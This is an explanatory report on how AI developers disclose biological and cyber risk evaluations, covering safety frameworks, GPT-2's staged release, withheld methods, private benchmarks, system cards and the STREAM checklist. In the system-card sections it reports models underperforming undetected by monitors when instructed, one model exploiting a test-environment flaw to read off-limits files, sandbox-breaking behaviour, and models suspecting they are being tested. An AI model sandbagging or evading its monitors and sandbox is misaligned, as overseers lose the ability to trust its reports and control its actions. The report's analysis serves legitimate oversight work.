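At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to identify and manage intolerable risks from advanced models and to publish their plans for doing so, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Under these voluntary commitments, companies should also disclose publicly how they are carrying them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

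This is similar to the Forum's division into public and trusted readers, but much less specific. The Seoul text doesn't list which results to publish, and each company decides for itself when an exception applies. A company could meet the commitment by describing its testing process well and publishing very few test results.

The safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul are only slightly more specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

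Anthropic scored highest on the transparency of evaluation results, at 77%, for promising summaries to the public and further reporting to government bodies, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. All 12 companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Without such a promise, a company could in principle decide how much of an unwelcome outside finding becomes public.

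Companies also differ in whom they make promises to. OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations, the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major deployment, but it scored only 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because its framework does not specify what it would share. Google DeepMind specifies what it would tell governments, though not precisely which governments, and does not commit to publishing evaluation results. Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's abilities, evaluations and risk classification, "with care taken to minimize information hazards". That qualification is sensible, but it does not specify what Microsoft would remove.

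OpenAI's promise applies when it deploys a model, whatever the tests show, so missing results after a major launch would fairly clearly break it. But the promise doesn't cover a model that OpenAI builds and decides not to deploy, which could be the most dangerous one. Google DeepMind instead aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds and poses a "material risk to overall public safety". A government that hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the model fell short of the threshold or the company judged the risk to be immaterial.

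Some promises have become weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's framework of February 2025 described what the company "would" do, while the August version used "may" throughout. For example, xAI now says only that it may give unredacted versions of its publications to vetted outside testers or government agencies. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were revising their study, which appears to quote the previous version, so Anthropic's scores may be out of date.

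These scores reflect what a company has promised better than what it does, as Stelling and colleagues themselves caution. For example, Google DeepMind's framework contains no commitment to publish evaluation results, but the Frontier Model Forum lists a 2025 Google report on how Gemini 3 Pro performed under that framework. The promise still matters, because a company that has not committed to publishing can stop when a result is inconvenient.

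### Later revisions and cyber results

The tiers are still preliminary. In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed only the March 2025 version and no equivalent for cyber evaluations. The Forum has written about related subjects, including its members' information-sharing agreement, which it described in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. Its February 2026 report on cyber risk covers thresholds, tests and safeguards, but not which results should be public. On its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the Forum promises expert review of its own cyber publications before release, which amounts to deciding case by case.

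The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) names standardised disclosure norms as future work. Evaluators would be open about their methods and aggregate results but keep sensitive test items private. The brief also notes that testing in many languages makes private items harder to protect, because translators, machine-translation services and annotation platforms may handle them.

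Much of the biology scheme would carry over easily to cyber. Many cyber benchmarks are already public, and a developer could report its scores on them in full. Elicitation would need more thought. Cyber tests often give a model hacking tools and other software, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers do this in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. If developers shared the details of their setups only within trusted networks, the public would have little basis for comparing different companies' models.

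A published risk level would also mean different things at different companies. As of January 2026, Amazon's cyber threshold concerned a model that helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's thresholds concerned the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, while Google DeepMind's referred more loosely to help with high-impact attacks. A report that a model has crossed its developer's threshold is therefore informative only to readers who know how that developer defines it.

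Cyber tests can also produce working attacks on other people's software, which the biology tiers have no category for. The tiers cover weaknesses in the AI model, which its developer can try to fix. A flaw the model finds in a web browser or an operating system has to go to whoever maintains that program, and the AI developer can't fix it by changing its own safeguards.

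## Open papers and what they leave out

Before 2019, AI researchers rarely had to decide which parts of a result to withhold. They normally published enough detail for others to reproduce the work, often with the code and the trained model. OpenAI had written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and it acted on this in February 2019.

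### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full version because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI still published a technical paper, benchmark scores, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version. The public could learn what GPT-2 could do, but OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, which others would have needed to use or rebuild the full model.

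Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and looked for misuse between releases. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for research on detecting machine-written text |
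| August | 774 million | First report on misuse and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements for signs of GPT-2 misuse. People there discussed misusing the model, but few had explicit plans, and OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning and had mostly lost interest by mid-May.

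Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media coverage of the first announcement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a review of the year that the decision to withhold the model had attracted even more attention than the quality of its writing. OpenAI's precaution therefore probably created a small attention hazard.

Four outside research groups also studied the model before its full release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The last increase was small, which OpenAI took as a reason to release the full model. However, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's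 own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate for practical use.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is hard to interpret because there was no second GPT-2 released all at once for comparison. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring also worked best on people who discussed their plans in public, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

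Many machine learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model as a publicity stunt, and many objected that it made the work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever.

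Critics could also point out that GPT-2 was easy to replicate. OpenAI had admitted in February that some researchers could do it, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had. By then, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to release his version, but he decided against it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

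The delay may still have been useful despite these replications. The forum users OpenAI was watching could probably have run a finished model but not trained one, which put them in the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. But withholding a model protects against such people only until one capable group publishes one. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had accepted that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2. Larger language models had come out since August, but OpenAI still released the last version, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

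### Leaving out the method

OpenAI could describe GPT-2's abilities freely because the description was of little use without the model. In chemistry, a description of the method can itself be hazardous. A Swiss government laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to give a talk on how people could misuse AI in its field. The company's software normally avoided toxic molecules. For the talk, its researchers made the software favour them, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

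Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result with two colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They described the general idea and gave the number of molecules, the running time and a chart of predicted toxicity. They left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides about the paper, Ekins notes that the Swiss laboratory approved the paper before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut more from it. The process took five months.

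It's unclear how much protection these cuts provided. The company's software was similar to programs anyone could download, and its training data came from a public database. The paper was mainly what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, since a skilled computational chemist might be able to work out much of the rest. The cuts would have been a bigger obstacle to someone with less training, but that person would also have had more trouble making the molecules.

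Some readers doubted that the paper had shown a serious danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*) that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. She thought new controls on the software might be premature without better evidence.

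But better evidence would have required more dangerous research. Urbina and Ekins decided not to narrow down the list of molecules or make any of them, and the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat. So all the toxicity figures are computer predictions. Publishing the method would have helped outsiders judge those predictions, but they still wouldn't have known whether anyone could make the molecules or whether the molecules would work.

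The paper did reach people who could act on it. Its authors briefed the White House science office, and Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He remains unsure about the decision and asks in his slides whether the paper "should" have been published at all.

### Letting vetted researchers apply for the data

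An open paper can also restrict its sensitive data to approved researchers. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025, took this approach. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. While preparing for a workshop in 2023, Wittmann and Horvitz, both of Microsoft, used AI tools to redesign a toxin on a computer. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, whose screening missed almost all of them.

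The researchers had prepared a paper for the workshop, but at the event the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they instead worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies and others on patches for the screening software, and published once the patches were widely in use. The patched software caught almost all the sequences that seemed likely to be hazardous.

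The researchers still had to decide how much of the method to reveal. When they consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some urged full transparency and others restraint. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected their first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because they had been trying to stop malicious people from reproducing it.

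The research team and *Science* settled on managed access, in which researchers apply to see the data and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent nonprofit, decides who may. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS divides the material into several levels of hazard, from low-risk summaries to working software. It can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

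Under managed access, unlike the trusted networks in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the authors don't need to know in advance who could use the information. A researcher they have never heard of can apply, and the company that did the research doesn't decide whether to grant access.

It also has drawbacks. The confidentiality agreement might prevent someone who finds an error from publishing the evidence. The committee could turn away a good researcher or approve a bad one, and IBBIS can't retrieve data that an approved user leaks.

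The main scientific uncertainty is how many of the redesigned proteins would have been toxic. Even full access would not resolve it, because nobody made the proteins for this study. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) returns to the subject with co-authors from DNA companies and IBBIS, so the people responsible for screening are evidently still working on the problem. Wittmann and Horvitz co-wrote both papers, so the new one is not an independent check of the earlier one.

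Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to endorse this kind of access for hazardous information. Others have since proposed extending it to software. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, to restrict access to each biological AI tool according to its risk.

### Removing the hazard before the experiment

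Researchers can publish more if they design the study so that there is little to withhold. In the February 2026 laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues used bacteria that don't cause disease and a harmless virus often used to carry genes into cells. They also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that materials from different tasks didn't combine to make anything dangerous. These choices allowed them to publish the design in detail.

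The Forum's tiers would keep most of that design within trusted networks, but the Forum helped pay for the trial, and one of its representatives sat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The Forum may see the tiers as a default that researchers can depart from when they use harmless materials. If so, writing that exception down would be useful.

The detail that Hong and colleagues published shows that their trial could have missed a real effect. They had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds of success. A reader who saw only the actual rates and the words "no significant difference" would probably have been too reassured.

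Hong and colleagues also combined all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. They estimated that a novice with an LLM was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which extends from LLMs making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

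The upper limit is probably the most useful part for policy, because it is some evidence against a very large effect. It applies only to novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these.

### Keeping test questions private

Benchmark designers often publish how a test works but withhold its questions. SecureBio, for example, designed the Virology Capabilities Test and doesn't post the full set of questions online, but supplies the test to organisations that have a reason to use it. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would provide existing evaluations, including this one, to the European Commission's AI Office.

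The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, but its questions are kept secret because a large collection of expert answers about why experiments fail could still be useful to someone with bad intentions. Withholding the questions also protects the test, because LLMs learn from huge amounts of internet text. If the questions and answers appear there, a model may memorise them and get a score that overstates its ability.

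Suppose a model can really answer 40% of a benchmark's questions, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of them, spread evenly across easy and hard ones. If *m* is the memorised share and *a* is the model's true accuracy, then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%.

If the test questions are public, a developer might conclude that its model had become much more dangerous when the model had only seen the answers. The developer could also train the model to refuse those particular questions, which would lower the score without making the model much safer.

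Unpublished test questions may not stay private, because whoever runs the test needs a copy, and that is sometimes the model's developer. The test's designers may therefore have to replace questions over time, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Readers also can't check whether the official answers are correct or whether the questions resemble real laboratory problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of the language model Beam, gives results for only 107 of the 279 questions in the July 2026 version of the Virology Capabilities Test, because the other 172 require images. It warns against treating these results as a score on the whole test, but readers can't judge how much difference the missing questions make without seeing the questions. Publishing a few harmless examples would help, as long as the test's designers then stopped counting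 those questions in the score.

### Checking, delay and permanence

Peer reviewers can find mistakes and also improve the decision about what to leave out, sometimes by asking for more disclosure. The drug-discovery paper's reviewers removed details, while *Science* asked the protein researchers for a study that others could reproduce. A developer that decides alone what to publish doesn't get either kind of correction.

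Outsiders can rerun only the parts of a study whose materials are shared. Anyone can check Hong and colleagues' statistics, but not their analysis of the transcripts, which are unpublished. Outsiders managed to replicate GPT-2 even though OpenAI had withheld the code and data. This is some evidence that omissions hinder honest researchers without stopping them, and that they won't stop a capable attacker either.

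Defenders don't always need an open paper. The DNA companies that worked with Microsoft had their patches before *Science* published the paper. It was more useful to people outside that group, such as makers of new screening tools, who might otherwise have repeated the same flaw.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages didn't make publication any easier to undo. In August 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might lead it to change its plans for the full model. It could have cancelled the last release, but people would have kept their copies of the smaller versions. A developer that is unsure about a detail can withhold it and still publish it later.

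However, publication delays are a problem when models change quickly. The protein paper appeared two years after the researchers found the problem. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last laboratory session, which is fast for a trial of that size, but OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models before the trial even ended. Open papers are therefore best for findings that stay useful for years, such as how to measure uplift or whether benchmark scores predict success in a laboratory. They usually appear too late to show what a new model can do when it goes on sale.

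## System cards as the standard public report

A system card is usually published with the model, so at launch it is often the only detailed public account of what the model can do in biology or hacking.

### From model cards to 200-page reports

In 2019 the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each trained model, a short document describing what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. McCaslin and colleagues describe the model card as the most widely adopted format for reporting on individual models. The "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 also covered the safeguards around the model. Outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from GPT-4, including with chemistry and biology, and OpenAI compared the model's answers before and after safety training.

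Some system cards are now as long as a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. About 16 cover chemical and biological tests, and 14 cover cyber tests. Another 27 cover the model's welfare, and 40 compare its general abilities, such as coding and office work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page that the company keeps editing. OpenAI published it on 3 September. By the end of the month, the company had corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test, rewritten parts of the alignment section, removed a chart, and added appendices on two more models and a new product. A dated log at the top lists these changes. Anyone who quotes a score from the card should therefore give the date they read it.

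### One biology test, from experiment to decision

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review of the system card, quotes the results of a test that informed this decision. Sixteen participants used the model to write research reports for a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and sixteen did so for one about rare earths (a group of metals). Graders then scored the reports.

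Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, but Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards for biology and cyber. Ordinary customers would therefore probably get less help than the participants did.

For a human baseline, Anthropic relied on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model. Graders thought the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work about seven and a half times faster by the graders' estimate. A control group would have been more convincing, since people can misjudge how long they would have taken without help.

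None of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. These failures of judgement are a plausible reason to think it can't replace a rare expert.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2. The graders' estimate of time saved almost doubled from 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, without changing the decision. If the decision depends on feasibility instead, readers need to know whether a model would have to score 5, 8 or 10. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

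A score in a threshold's range doesn't always settle the decision either. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a version of the model with reduced safety training scored in the range associated with its threshold for harmful manipulation. It classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, and Anthropic did disclose the score. But when a company discounts a test after a worrying result, readers should ask whether it would have raised the same objections to a reassuring one.

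### The evidence about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The card's summary justifies the CB-2 decision mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Readers therefore also need the Mythos 5.1 card to assess the argument. The tests in that card that are relevant to CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting which versions of the protein shell of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, can still package genetic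 material.

Anthropic said it held the Mythos 5.1 judgement "with some uncertainty". In June it had described its decision on the previous model, Mythos 5, as much less clear than those on earlier models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July, it reasoned that the model was no riskier than Mythos 5 in this area. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 is therefore based on a comparison with a model whose own assessment was uncertain.

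Comparing each model with the last one uses existing evidence efficiently, but it can hide gradual change. If five models in a row were each 5% better than the one before, a developer could truthfully call each improvement modest, even though the fifth would be about 28% better than the starting point (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). A developer could guard against this by also comparing every new model with the same earlier model, and by stating in advance what result would cross the threshold.

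### How much the biology tests can show

The most detailed outside critique of these biology sections is *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI. It covers what eight developers had published. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common public benchmarks were already largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

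The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that outscores them has impressive knowledge of why experiments fail. But Ho and Berg were sceptical that doing well on any set of written questions shows that a beginner could use the model to make a weapon. A high score is therefore ambiguous, although a low one is good evidence of low risk.

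Their best example of missing detail comes from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Its card included a trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline:

5 × 25% = 125%.

If the maximum score is 100%, no model could reach the threshold, because even a perfect plan would be only four times better than the baseline. The threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't specify the range. It also kept the marking scheme private. The scheme might help an attacker by showing what a good plan contains, but Anthropic could surely have published the range of possible scores without that risk.

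Ho and Berg also found that the tests neglected two obstacles that sceptics consider important, hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this problem in the Opus 4 card, saying that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. The laboratory trial published by Hong and colleagues in 2026 was the kind of study Ho and Berg wanted, but it lasted eight weeks, far too long for a developer to repeat before every release.

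Despite these criticisms, they concluded that Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous. Weak evidence is enough to support that claim, though it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### What five developers report

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about their 2025 models. The table combines its findings on Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and OpenAI's GPT-5 with the September 2026 system cards for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

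| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026): reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with reasons | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026): matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every reported test; no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (2025): treated as "High"; six groups of tests, one run by SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra (2026): reached "Critical", the first OpenAI model to do so |
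| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): below the early-warning level; three multiple-choice benchmarks and open questions set by experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): passed an early-warning level, but not the capability threshold itself |
| xAI | Grok 4 (2025): results on four benchmarks; no classification under a safety framework | Grok 4 (2025): results on two benchmarks; no classification |
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025): stated that Meta ran tests; no methods, scope or classification | Llama 4 (2025): the abilities tested and the general approach |

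These entries are better evidence of how companies report than of how dangerous their current models are, because system cards go out of date quickly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month.

The amount of detail developers published varied widely in 2025. The biology section was 12 pages long in the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, five in the card for GPT-5, three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Grok 4. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud disclosed nothing about biological or cyber tests of the models in the comparison. It would be hard to fit the methods, human baselines and reasoning for several tests on a single page, though a long section can still describe bad tests.

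xAI and Meta left out different things. xAI gave benchmark scores without saying whether they crossed any threshold, so readers could compare Grok 4 with other models but couldn't tell what would have made xAI act differently. Meta said that it had tested whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help people attack with chemical or biological weapons, but the public couldn't see how it had done so. Google's early-warning level is a useful addition to a yes-or-no decision, because it shows outsiders that a model is getting close to a threshold.

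Disclosure can improve quickly. When Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025, they knew of no information from xAI about biological testing. xAI's Grok 4 card, dated that August, includes four benchmarks.

Even when cyber sections use the same benchmarks, readers have to check the test setups before comparing scores, because two companies can run the same benchmark with different tools and time limits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's scores as 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, and Anthropic uses both benchmarks in its card for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI warns that even the scores in its own successive cards are generally not directly comparable, because its tests and graders change. Astra's score of 100% also means that ExploitBench can't measure further improvement.

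The conclusions are even harder to compare. OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical" because, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction at every stage. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in its safety framework when it released Sonnet 4.5. A reader who looked only for a threshold decision might therefore conclude that Astra was dangerous and Sonnet 4.5 wasn't, even though the companies hadn't judged the models by the same criteria.

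### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has more than 20 questions in six groups. Medicine has had similar rules for reporting clinical trials for decades.

| Group | What the developer should report |
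|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability and threat model tested, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading criteria were written, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques used |
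| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none and what the comparison was instead |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

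This level of detail is useful when a developer makes small changes to a test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but readers can't compare o3's score with published scores on the original unless they know exactly what changed.

The last group is the most demanding. Readers can check a prediction when the next model appears. If a developer expected its next model to stay below a threshold and the model crossed it, the developer's later reassurances would deserve less trust. Review time matters because developers often write cards to commercial deadlines, and a team that receives its results the day before launch has little chance to investigate a strange one. Reporting disagreements would show whether a confident conclusion was a close call inside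 the company.

STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of the system card. They give these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the card includes a statement from that body. For example, a developer might hide the pathogen in an example question while an institute confirms that the question is realistic and relevant. Readers would then rely on the institute as well as the company selling the model. McCaslin and colleagues mark several items as especially likely to need this treatment and allow it for others where publication would be against the public interest.

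McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the reporting and not the test itself, so a developer could satisfy the whole checklist while reporting on a useless benchmark. The first version concentrates on benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Even a complete report might not allow outsiders to repeat the tests, because developers often test private versions of their models.

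STREAM shares three authors with the comparison by Reed and colleagues, which found that three leading reports from spring 2025 gave no example question and no concrete conditions that would disprove their conclusions. These are two of the easier items on the list to provide, so developers could have improved their reports considerably without running new experiments.

### Arguments for and against system cards

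System cards are useful partly because they appear regularly. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in July 2026, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos 5.2 in November against the same two chemical and biological thresholds. That let Mowshowitz notice how much the graders' estimate had risen between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Outsiders can also build on the series. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the reports into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in their safety evidence.

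A card can also link a result to the company's response. OpenAI reported that Astra had reached the Critical level and listed the measures it took, including stricter isolation during development, encryption of the saved model and monitoring of all the model's tool use. A company that publishes a finding like this and then fails to act on it is easier to criticise than one that published only a benchmark score in a research paper.

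Developers include unflattering results in system cards, which suggests they don't treat the cards purely as advertising. OpenAI disclosed that when it instructed Astra to underperform in a test, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

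The developer chooses the tests for a system card, runs most of them and writes the conclusions. Ho and Berg argue that companies have an incentive to test biological abilities too little or to underreport them, since a worrying result can mean extra safeguards that inconvenience customers. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but a reader with only the company's own report would have trouble telling an honest selection of tests from a misleading one.

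System cards are not peer reviewed before publication. OpenAI corrected its Astra health scores almost three weeks after launch. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after it appeared, removing, among other changes, a quotation that had come from a different model. It's good that both companies listed their corrections, but outside reviewers might have caught these errors earlier, along with any larger ones that nobody has noticed.

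Developers can also publish too little. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI card, Mowshowitz called the card "stingy" next to Anthropic's and said he was not confident that OpenAI's tests would detect new dangerous capabilities. He wanted every company to run all the tests that any of them runs. This would make the results much easier to compare, but companies would have to share their private tests, which increases the chance of a leak.

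Cards also help to sell models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model leads on most of its internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences, including protein design and organic chemistry. In the safety section, it argues that the same model can't replace rare biological experts. These claims can both be true, since a model may be excellent at defined tasks but poor at judging which ones matter. But the company benefits commercially from the claim about benchmarks and avoids a stricter classification through the claim about experts, so it would be useful for the card to discuss the two sets of results together.

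Cyber results make especially good publicity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The difference is about 150 flaws, which can be presented as a rise of 8.3 percentage points or, to sound larger, as a relative increase of 10.2%. All the flaws were already public, so a careful reader would want to know how many the model could have read about in training.

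Two findings weaken the evidence behind any claim that a model lacks an ability, and better reporting can't fix this. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any recent earlier Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform unnoticed when told to, though this doesn't show that Astra does so by itself.

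System cards are good evidence of what a developer decided and what reasons it was willing to defend in public, but much weaker evidence that the decision was right, especially when the developer concludes that its model is below a threshold.

### Reports by outside evaluators

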